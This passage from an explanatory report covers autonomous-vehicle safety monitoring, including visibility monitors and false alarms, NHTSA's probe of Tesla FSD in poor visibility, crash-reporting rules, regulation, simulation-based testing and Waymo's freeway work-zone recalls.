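0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 1 / 106

Limiting false alarms to even one per 100 miles is hard. At 35 mph, the car takes nearly three hours to drive that far, and a monitor that checks ten times a second makes about 103,000 checks. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise more than 5,000 false alarms. Engineers can require four flagged checks in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. If the errors were independent, four given checks in a row would all be wrongly flagged only once in 160,000 times. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so one odd shadow can easily trigger all four.

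How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what each alarm triggers. A fleet driving 6 million miles a week would have about 60,000 false alarms and 570 real ones. If each alarm only made the car slow down for a moment, passengers might hardly notice. If each took a remote assistant one minute, the alarms would keep about six assistants busy day and night. If each made the car stop in its lane, the fleet would make about 60,000 unnecessary stops a week, some in fast traffic. With this monitor, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 105 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one.

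Engineers can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor then misses more dangerous situations. If a higher threshold cut false alarms by 90% and lowered the detection rate from 95% to 80%, about 7% of alarms would be real instead of 1%, but the monitor would miss four times as many dangerous situations.

Unnecessary braking has led to defect investigations. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas that it had opened in 2022, after finding little evidence that the braking was dangerous (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This suggests that false alarms may be tolerable if they only slow the car, though the investigation was not specifically about visibility monitors. NHTSA was still investigating the opposite problem in Teslas, a monitor that raised alarms too late or not at all.

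### Tesla's monitor in glare, fog and dust

When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it gave its supervised Full Self-Driving software (FSD) a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras could no longer work properly and warn the driver. In 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (PE24031), after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

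One of the four crashes killed Johna Story, aged 71, in Arizona in November 2023. She had got out of a car on a highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding glare, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Video from the Tesla, described by Carscoops, shows sunlight hiding the road ahead, but also a car slowing down in the next lane, vehicles parked on the shoulder and a bystander waving. A monitor could have treated these signs as reasons to slow down even though the road was invisible. The driver told police that by the time the stopped cars came into view, there was "no place to go to avoid them".

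By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's FSD system, in which one person died and one was injured. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until "immediately before the crash", or both. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions with missing or late alerts. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

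Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. It would probably not have changed the other six.

These crashes can't show how often the monitor works, because if it warns a driver in time and the driver brakes, there is no crash for NHTSA to count. According to MarketBeat, Tesla said in April 2026 that its customers had driven nearly 10 billion miles with FSD, but that total doesn't show how many were in poor visibility. NHTSA also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden some crashes. Even so, glare and fog are common, and several failures of the same kind are good evidence of a weakness in the monitor.

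On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). In its opening report, NHTSA expresses concern about both the original and updated monitors and adds six recent incidents that may be related.

### What NHTSA asked and what Tesla has answered

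NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, asks Tesla for the figures outsiders would need to judge the monitor. These include its thresholds, its counts of correct, false and missed detections, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. Tesla must also report how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. NHTSA also asks which conditions the monitor cannot recognise at all, and whether changes that reduced false braking also made it miss more real cases.

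In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's reasons and any safety tests. Without the chime, false alerts are less annoying, but a driver who is looking away from the screen can easily miss a real one. NHTSA has also asked whether 15 public statements are accurate, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". An owner who believes that claim has little reason to take over in fog unless an alert appears.

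The letter also requests material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla's detailed defence is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that publishing its answers would help competitors and asks NHTSA to keep the marked information confidential forever. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later answer that has no public version.

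Tesla has publicly pointed to better cameras and software. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company described a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. This could help if ordinary image processing had discarded useful detail, but it cannot recover light that fog scattered before it reached the lens. A year later, according to MarketBeat, Musk said that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the filings referred to older vehicles. But TTNews reports that executives said Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles. NHTSA's investigation also covers newer cars, including those from model year 2026.

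Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 requests, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about crash details, driver alerts and false braking. The investigation was still running when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported on a crash of 13 October. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

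### When there is no driver to warn

With FSD (Supervised), the driver may notice a problem that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of dangerous situations and an attentive driver notices 90% of those. Then 0.5% go unnoticed, compared with 5% in a car without a driver. The real benefit is probably smaller, because glare also affects human eyes and people pay less attention when a car usually drives well. In October, a Tesla hit a parked police car in California. Its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though they had not confirmed that FSD was on.

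At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 m to stop, so an alert must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed. An alert "immediately before the crash" is therefore almost useless. A driverless car can avoid most of this reaction time by braking itself, but it still has to recognise the problem.

Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who notices thick fog cannot take over. The car has to slow down, pull over or stop by itself, and if the cameras are the problem, it has to do this with poor images. A car with several kinds of sensor could rely on those that still worked.

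A camera-only car needs its alarm to go off while the cameras can still find a safe place to stop. An earlier alarm requires a more sensitive threshold, which causes more false alarms and interrupted trips. If the alarm comes too late in fog, the car may have to stop in its lane, where other drivers who also can't see well could hit it.

### Why the monitor can fail with the driving software

A monitor often uses the same cameras as the driving software and sometimes the same neural network. The energy score, for example, comes from the logits of the network it is supposed to check. If the network has learned that smooth, pale areas are sky, it may give a pale lorry a very high logit for "sky". The energy is then low, so the monitor raises no alarm. A separate network trained on the same images can make the same mistake.

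Suppose the driving software misses 1,000 hazards, and its monitor missed 5% of such failures in testing. If the monitor fails independently of the driving software, it would miss 50 of the 1,000 failures. But if glare caused 100 of them and also disabled the monitor, it would miss those 100 and 5% of the other 900, or 145 in total. That is almost three times as many as expected from the test result, without any change to the monitor's software.

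The crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead and gave no timely alert fit this pattern, but NHTSA has not established that a shared cause was responsible. A badly chosen threshold could have had the same effect.

A monitor is less likely to fail at the same time as the driving system if it uses different information. Radar can reveal a vehicle that the cameras miss in fog. A camera-only car can use its stored map if the map includes landmarks. If the map shows a large sign 80 m ahead and the cameras cannot find it, visibility may be below 80 m, or somebody may have removed the sign. A remote assistant is a less independent check than it seems, because the assistant sees images from the same blinded cameras.

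Engineers can measure how often the monitor and the driving software fail together by testing the monitor on scenes that the driving software got wrong. A monitor might flag 95% of all foggy images but only 60% of those in which the software missed a pedestrian. The 60% figure better reflects how much protection the monitor gives.

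## How operators and regulators find faults across a fleet

A monitor inside one car has to judge the scene in front of it within seconds, while the operator's engineers have more time and can compare thousands of cars. One wide turn at a junction is weak evidence of a fault, but if forty cars make the same wide turn in the week after an update, the update is a likely cause. To notice such a pattern, the engineers have to save the right recordings, sort them, and find out how often cars handled the same situation well.

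### From the car to the engineer

A robotaxi's sensors produce far more data than it can send over a mobile network. The car therefore keeps a rolling recording and saves a section of it when a trigger occurs, such as hard braking, a collision or a request for remote assistance. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described 221 triggers in a conference talk in 2021. One saved a clip when radar and cameras disagreed, and another when a vehicle ahead seemed to be speeding up with its brake lights on. Such contradictions suggest an error even when there is no correct answer to compare against.

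Triggers work poorly for errors that look like normal driving. A car that mistakes a stopped school bus for a parked lorry may drive past it without braking or asking for help. Staff can look for these errors in random samples of ordinary driving, but this is slow. Suppose an error of this kind happens once every 10,000 miles. A fleet driving 6 million miles a week would make it 600 times a week, and staff who reviewed 0.1% of the driving would see it about once every 12 days.

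Next, software or staff classify the saved clips. If 3,000 cars each saved ten clips a day and a person needed two minutes per clip, the work would take 1,000 hours a day. Software therefore has to sort most of the clips and leave the serious or doubtful ones to people. If it misclassifies a clip, the event may be missing from every later count.

When engineers recognise a new kind of failure, they search stored driving for similar events. A neural network can convert each clip into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar lists. A computer then finds the clips whose lists are closest to that of the failure. Zoox found 62 needless lane crossings in its records, but no other case like the one in which a robotaxi drove into a fire scene. An empty search can mean that the failure is rare, or that no trigger made the vehicles save the earlier cases. Engineers also need to find similar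 encounters that went well, so that they can calculate a failure rate.

A committee then judges the risk from how often the failure occurs and how much harm it could do. Waymo decided to issue an urgent fix 38 days after the first school-bus event it linked to its August 2025 release. The European Commission has proposed guidance for new UN rules under which a manufacturer would analyse every occurrence but could decide against a correction after weighing the effects of the change, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). This is reasonable, since an update that removes a minor fault can introduce a worse one, but it gives the committee a lot of discretion.

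### Measurements that test a safety claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped write, links the claims in a safety case to measurements called safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, the claim no longer holds.

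Suppose a safety case claims that the cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. The indicator is the number of wrong passes divided by the number of encounters. Over 5,000 encounters, the claim implies an average of at most 0.5 wrong passes. If the fleet makes three, the claim is probably false, because if it were true, the chance of three or more would be at most about 1.4%. The engineers can conclude this even if nobody was hurt.

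The number of wrong passes found depends on whose records are used. Suppose the cars meet 1,000 stopped buses but misclassify five as lorries and drive past them. The cars' own records would show 995 encounters and no wrong passes, but cameras on the buses could reveal all five.

A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, from leading indicators, which count warning signs such as near misses. The researchers tested several indicators on SHRP2, a data set of everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Ranking a random crash against a random stretch of normal driving by distance to the vehicle ahead rates the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Using time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, gives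 about 83%, and guessing would give 50%. The data came from human drivers, so a driverless fleet may need different thresholds.

Engineers can use an indicator to compare releases only if its definition stays the same. Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. In July 2026, NHTSA asked the company how it defines the term and whether the definition or formula has changed.

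### Running new software silently

In silent testing, also called shadow mode, a car runs a new release alongside the current one. Both receive the same sensor data, but only the current release controls the car. The car records the moments when their plans differ. In a car with a human driver, engineers can also compare the new release's plan with what the driver did. Karpathy said that Tesla ran seven rounds of shadow mode while preparing to stop using radar, and added the errors from each round to its training data.

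This method could work well for the school-bus fault of August 2025. The current release would keep the car waiting while the new one planned to set off, which would be easy to detect. A silent test covering 3,000 school-bus encounters would likely catch a failure that occurs once in 1,000. Waymo reports thousands of these encounters a week, so a test across the fleet might take only about a week if the cars had enough spare computing power.

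But silent testing is open-loop, like Waymo's test on rare scenes, so it can't show what would have happened with the new release in control. It also misses mistakes that both releases make, because it saves only the differences between them.

Two releases can also differ as often as a runtime monitor raises false alarms, and someone would have to review each difference to decide which release, if either, was right.

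### Comparing new data with training data

Engineers can test for drift by checking whether recent driving still resembles the training data. For a simple quantity such as image brightness, they compare its distribution in the two sets. For whole images, they can train a second network to distinguish training images from recent ones. The network will be right about half the time if nothing has changed. An accuracy of 70% means that something is different, and the images the network distinguishes most easily may show what changed.

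With so much data, nearly every difference is statistically significant. Suppose 1% of the training scenes contain roadworks, compared with 1.1% of a million new scenes. If the scenes are independent, the standard error of the new share is:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points

The increase is ten times that, so chance is an implausible explanation. Yet with the error rates used earlier, 5% in work zones and 0.1% elsewhere, the increase would raise the overall error rate only from 0.149% to 0.154%. A fleet's engineers therefore need to set their alarms by the likely effect on driving. If they relied on statistical significance instead, 1,000 tests a week at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed.

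Operators can find ageing sensors by comparing cars. If one car's lidar receives 20% less light from a wall than other cars' lidars do on the same afternoon, the cause is more likely to be dirt or wear than the weather. The operator can clean the sensor to tell dirt from wear.

### Crash reports to NHTSA

Outsiders rarely get access to these records. A main source for US regulators is the reports of certain crashes that a standing order requires from just over 100 companies. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a last-moment takeover by the driver does not exempt a crash from reporting.

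| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing, but none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other crash with damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
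| Less damage, but the car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report |
| No physical impact | No report | No report |

The previous version required companies to report every crash of an automated driving system, and to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defends the longer deadline because the agency often did not follow up for several days. The agency expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on driver assistance, though the driver-assistance figure is a high estimate.

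NHTSA has since kept these rules unchanged. According to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), some commenters asked for broader reporting, but NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. The agency calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and also uses complaints and media reports to decide what to investigate. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

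These crash reports do not have to include a car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anything, or a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. Crash reports alone would probably not have revealed the "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders that NHTSA warned developers about on 8 July 2026 (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026).

The public versions of the reports can also omit the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its approved operating conditions, because a company may ask NHTSA to keep these confidential. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether crashes began with a particular update. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants the reports to include miles driven, any remote assistance and any attempt to reach a minimal risk condition.

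Some of the data are also wrong. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. It also warns that its charts may count a crash twice if the agency cannot match two reports of the same event.

### Crashes missing from Tesla's data

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. When NHTSA investigated Tesla's supervised system in poor visibility, Tesla described limits in its internal data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened while the system was on. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined.

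Tesla itself described these limits, and it does not appear to have replied publicly to NHTSA's conclusion. Neither the agency nor the company has published an estimate of how many crashes are missing. Data from a crash that never reached Tesla's servers may be lost for good, but the company can search again for any recordings it mislabeled.

Incomplete data can also create a false trend. If the number of crashes stayed the same but Tesla went from identifying 60% of them to 90%, its reports would increase by half. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every relevant crash in which the system was on within 15 seconds of impact. It also asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, divided between the supervised system, other assistance features and manual driving. NHTSA could use these figures to calculate crash rates, but the rates would be too low if crashes were missing.

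### Disengagements, citations and videos

California's testing rules made another measure, the disengagement, well known. A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the automated system or the system hands over control. Under the state's original rules, companies had to report their disengagements and test miles every year and report any collision within ten days.

Disengagement rates depend heavily on where and how a company tests. Suppose the same software needs one takeover per 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and one per 1,000 miles in a city centre. A company that does 90% of its testing in the suburbs and the rest in the city will report one takeover per 6,900 miles, while a company with the opposite split will report one per 1,100. A company can also lower its count by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous. The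 measure is least useful for cars that carry passengers without a test driver, because nobody is there to take over.

Police citations don't depend on the company's records, but an officer or a camera has to catch the car, and many traffic laws are written for cars with a driver who can receive the ticket. California's Assembly Bill 1777 lets police issue notices to the manufacturer instead from July 2026. Cameras on school buses record violations more consistently, but not all buses have them. Passengers' videos tend to show dramatic events and leave out what happened before, but they can reveal problems that no crash report covers, such as the screen in Wuhan that kept cutting off a stranded passenger's calls for help.

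Two incomplete sources can be used together to estimate how many events both have missed. Suppose an operator's monitoring finds 20 school-bus violations in a city and the bus cameras find 15, with 12 on both lists. The operator found 12 of the cameras' 15, or 80%, so its own 20 are probably about 80% of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two lists contain 23 different violations, so about two are missing from both. The estimate assumes that the sources miss violations independently. If both tend to miss violations in the dark, the true total is higher. A school district and an operator could do this calculation by exchanging the dates and times of the violations.

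### Monitoring duties in UN and British law

A UN forum adopted rules for automated driving in June 2026. They legally require manufacturers to continuously monitor their vehicles' performance on the road and report on it, and each vehicle to store safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting in the draft rules: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The periodic reports could reveal a gradual decline that no single crash report would show.

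The regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service reports than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). If a manufacturer's monitoring triggers miss a kind of failure, the authorities may have no test result that reveals it.

The rules exist in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to it, and it will fail if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise, it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to enter into force within about a month. The other version is a parallel global technical regulation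 under a different agreement, to which the United States belongs. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries in that agreement are expected to start incorporating the regulation into their own law, but they can decide not to if they explain why.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to arrange monitoring of how authorised vehicles perform and to publish a yearly report. It also allows the government to demand information from companies and makes it an offence to withhold certain safety information. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame. It became law in May 2024, but much of the scheme depends on further regulations, and the government's target for full implementation was the second half of 2027.

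*In use monitoring of AVs*, by the British transport research company TRL, proposes that manufacturers send the regulator periodic data, including data on events that need no immediate report. The regulator would look for trends and decide what to investigate. The proposed system resembles the UN's periodic reports but is not law.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments to the UN rules on in-service monitoring in October 2026. Japan raised the concern that when a single neural network does all the driving, investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or trace its cause, even if the car has recorded the whole event.

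## How faults are repaired and whether the repairs hold

After finding a fault, the operator usually keeps its cars away from the dangerous situation while engineers look for the cause, change the software or the map, and test the result. It then installs the update, watches how the cars behave, and lets them back into that situation. A repair can fail at any of these steps. In 2026, Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes after two rounds of corrections.

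### Restricting, diagnosing and changing

An operator can restrict its cars' routes within hours, but new software usually takes weeks. A restriction works only if the operator knows where the situation will occur. Taking the cars off freeways keeps them out of every freeway work zone. If the operator instead routes them around a list of planned work zones, they can still encounter any that aren't listed. For example, if there are 200 work zones a week on the fleet's routes and the list includes 95% of them, the cars will still encounter ten.

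Engineers look for the cause of a fault by checking the recording of the event one software stage at a time. Suppose the perception software missed a line of cones and the car drove through a gap between them into a closed lane. The engineers can add the missing cones to the perception output and rerun the planner. If the new path still enters the closed lane, better perception alone would not have prevented the error.

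This is harder with an end-to-end network, which produces no separate list of objects to edit. Engineers have to alter the images instead, for example by making the cones brighter, and see whether the path changes.

Engineers then choose what to change. A map correction takes minutes, but it fixes the problem at only one location and only until the road crew moves the cones. A new rule in the code, such as a higher penalty for entering a coned-off lane, applies everywhere but covers only the cases the programmer anticipated. Retraining a network on more examples of work zones may cover layouts that nobody anticipated, but it needs the most testing because it can break behavior that worked before.

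### Replaying past events

The cheapest test is to replay the recorded sensor data to the new release as if it were live. This shows within minutes whether the software now detects the closure and plans a path that stays out of it.

But a replay is open-loop, meaning the recording doesn't respond to what the new software does, so it can't show whether the car would have got through safely. Suppose the recorded car held 55 mph and the new release brakes at 3 m/s². The braking car would be 6 m behind the recorded one after two seconds and 24 m behind after four. The recorded images would then show the road from the wrong place, and the recorded traffic wouldn't react to the braking. A lorry that had followed at a safe distance in the original drive would pass straight through the braking car in the replay.

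Engineers therefore rebuild the scene in three dimensions so that a computer can redraw it from the car's new position. They also replace the recorded traffic with simulated drivers who react to the car. Redrawing works well close to the original path but gets worse further away, because the original sensors did not record some surfaces.

Engineers replay long stretches of uneventful freeway driving as well as the bad events, and count the unnecessary reactions, because a more sensitive release also raises more false alarms. For example, cones often stand on the shoulder after a crew has left. If the new release brakes hard for them at 55 mph, the repair has created a new danger.

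### What learned world simulators add

Since 2025, several developers have presented neural networks that generate sensor data. Wayve, a British developer, introduced GAIA-2 in March 2025, and in October 2025 Tesla showed a simulator that generates the views from its cars' cameras. In February 2026, Waymo presented a world model that generates both camera images and lidar data. It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose simulator from Google DeepMind.

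A world model receives recent sensor data and the car's next action, and predicts what the sensors will record next. The driving software reacts to this prediction, which makes the test closed-loop. The simulated car can leave the recorded path because the model has learned from recorded driving how a scene changes when a car brakes or turns.

Engineers can also create many versions of one recorded event. For a road closure, combining five cone spacings, four kinds of lighting, six traffic densities and three types of work vehicle gives 360 versions. A fix that works on the original recording but fails in 100 of these versions is too narrow. Some world models can also use a text instruction or a sketch of the road to produce scenes that no car in the fleet has recorded.

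A world model generates each moment from the previous one, so small errors build up, and a cone may drift or vanish. A worse problem for repairs is that the model, like the driving software, was trained on few strange closures because they are rare. It may turn a strange closure into an ordinary one, and the driving software would then pass because the simulator had made the test easier.

### How engineers check a simulator's realism

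A common measure, the Fréchet distance, compares a large set of generated clips with a large set of real ones. A neural network converts each clip into a list of numbers, and the measure compares how the numbers are distributed. For a single number that follows a bell curve in both sets, with means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the squared distance is:

*d*² = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)²

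Suppose the number has a mean of 5 in both sets, but a standard deviation of 2 in the real clips and 1 in the generated ones. The squared distance is only 1, but a value above 9 occurs in about one in 44 real clips and one in 32,000 generated clips. A simulator can therefore get a fairly good score while leaving out nearly all the extreme scenes, which are the ones a repair has to handle.

Another check is to run the same detector on a real scene and on its generated copy. If the detector finds a worker in only one of them, the copy is unsuitable for that test, even if people can't tell the two apart. Artificial fog can also look realistic and still be unsuitable for testing.

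Simulated traffic must itself be tested for realism. Waymo runs a public competition in which each entry generates 32 possible eight-second continuations of a real traffic scene. The score depends on how probable the recorded speeds, gaps and positions are, judging by those continuations.

The most useful check on a repair is to run the old release in the simulator too. If the old release drove into seven of ten closures on the road but only one of ten in simulation, the simulated closures are too easy, and a pass by the new release is weak evidence that the repair works. Waymo's public filings on freeway work zones contain no simulation results, so outsiders can't tell whether its simulator reproduced the failures.

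### Releasing an update in stages

Simulation cannot rule out every regression, so operators usually install an update on a few cars first. For example, a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles would occur about 60 times a week if the release containing it were installed across a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week.

| Share of fleet updated | Miles in a week | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
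|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10% | 600,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 100% | 6,000,000 | 60 | almost certain |

Installing the update on 10% of cars for a week would almost certainly reveal the new fault, with a tenth as many failures as a full release. But the other 90% would keep the old fault for that week. Restricting where cars drive makes the delay safer, but cars that stay off freeways provide no evidence of whether they now handle freeway work zones. The operator therefore has to send some back with test drivers, or lift the restriction gradually and watch closely.

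Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, require manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. The manufacturer must know which version each vehicle runs, protect updates against tampering and assess whether an update affects anything that the authorities approved. If it does, the authorities may have to extend the approval before the manufacturer installs the update. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous version or to a safe state. These rules cover how updates are managed and installed, but a vehicle can still drive badly after a correctly installed update. In the United States, which does not apply the regulation, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the main public record of a safety repair is the recall.

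### Recalls when the operator owns every car

Under US federal law, a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. The report must identify the vehicles, estimate how many have the defect, describe the defect and the remedy, and list the main events that led to the decision. The manufacturer can add missing information later, as NHTSA required Waymo to do after its flood recall.

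For a privately owned car, the repair starts with the recall. The manufacturer writes to the owners, some of whom never respond. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them remotely, so it can reach every vehicle. It can also finish the repair before it files a recall. According to Waymo, its recall over chains and gates concerned software that it had already replaced in a November 2024 release, six months before the recall. Its school-bus filing also came after the update. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates Waymo's report on work zones to 12 June, and The Straits Times gives the dates of the two November recalls.

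| Waymo recall | Filed | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chains, gates and similar barriers | 12 May 2025 | Release of 7 November 2024 |
| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | Complete on 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway work zones | 12 June 2026 | Complete on 29 June 2026 |
| Police directing traffic | 19 November 2026 | Complete on 6 November 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | In development when filed |

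News of a recall is therefore weak evidence that the cars are still dangerous. In three of these five cases, the affected software was no longer on the cars when the recall was reported. A completed recall shows that every car has the new software, but not that the software works. NHTSA does not test or approve remedies in advance, though it can investigate them afterwards, as it is doing with the school-bus update.

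### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a work zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. All six closures were planned. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made "operational mitigations" that improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

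Despite these measures, on 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the work zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Giving too much priority to other hazards could, for example, lead a car to move through a gap in the cones to get away from a slow vehicle ahead.

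Elliot Slade was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when his robotaxi entered a construction zone. He told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that there were signs, lights and police ahead, "and it sped up". Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its safety board asked for more data on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Recall 26E035 covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. In the original version of the filing, which NHTSA dates 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". It had begun installing the update on 16 June.

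According to the more detailed amended version of 2 July, the new software was better at recognising freeway work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

The design was sensible because it addressed both suspected causes and limited the harm if the car still entered a work zone. With braking at 5 m/s², a car needs about 60 m to stop from 55 mph but only 12.5 m from 25 mph, not counting reaction time. But the car slows down only if it detects that it may be in a work zone. If it doesn't, it keeps its speed and may not request help from a remote assistant either.

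Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. Press reports dated the return to July, perhaps because riders did not notice it until then. The amended filing gives no test results and no count of work zones the cars had passed correctly.

### Eleven more entries

Waymo added freeways in Austin in September. It recorded eight more cases of a car entering a closed freeway lane between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes these figures from the documents for recall 26E086. Road crews or police had closed the lanes with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the filing in Tiền Phong.

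Two of the events became public quickly. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock in which police slow all the lanes behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way, according to Rivers. The Burlingame incident is presumably among the first eight events, not the three of 9 November.

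On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its operating scope to make its cars less likely to encounter closed lanes. Three days later, three cars continued into a work zone marked with cones. The company added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, by which time all 4,488 vehicles had an interim remedy, which Rivers describes as taking them off freeways altogether. Tiền Phong gives no details of the first restriction, but it probably relied on a list of known closures, in which case it would not have covered any that Waymo didn't know about.

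Waymo's chronology lists no events for the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and 1 October, then eleven in less than six weeks. The repair may have worked until a later release weakened it. More traffic may also have passed through night work zones in autumn, or Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles. The company may also have looked back only as far as October when it prepared the filing.

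Even if no such events occurred that summer, their absence would be weaker evidence than it seems. The 13 entries for April and May fall on only three dates, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. If the software fails at one work-zone layout in 50, and every car that arrives at such a layout drives in, a fleet could pass 20 work zones 100 times each, or 2,000 times in total, and still have a 67% chance of seeing no failure. To reduce that chance to 5%, the cars would have to pass about 150 different work zones. An operator deciding when to lift a restriction should therefore consider the number of different work zones the cars have passed as well as the total number of passes.

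### California's freeway ban

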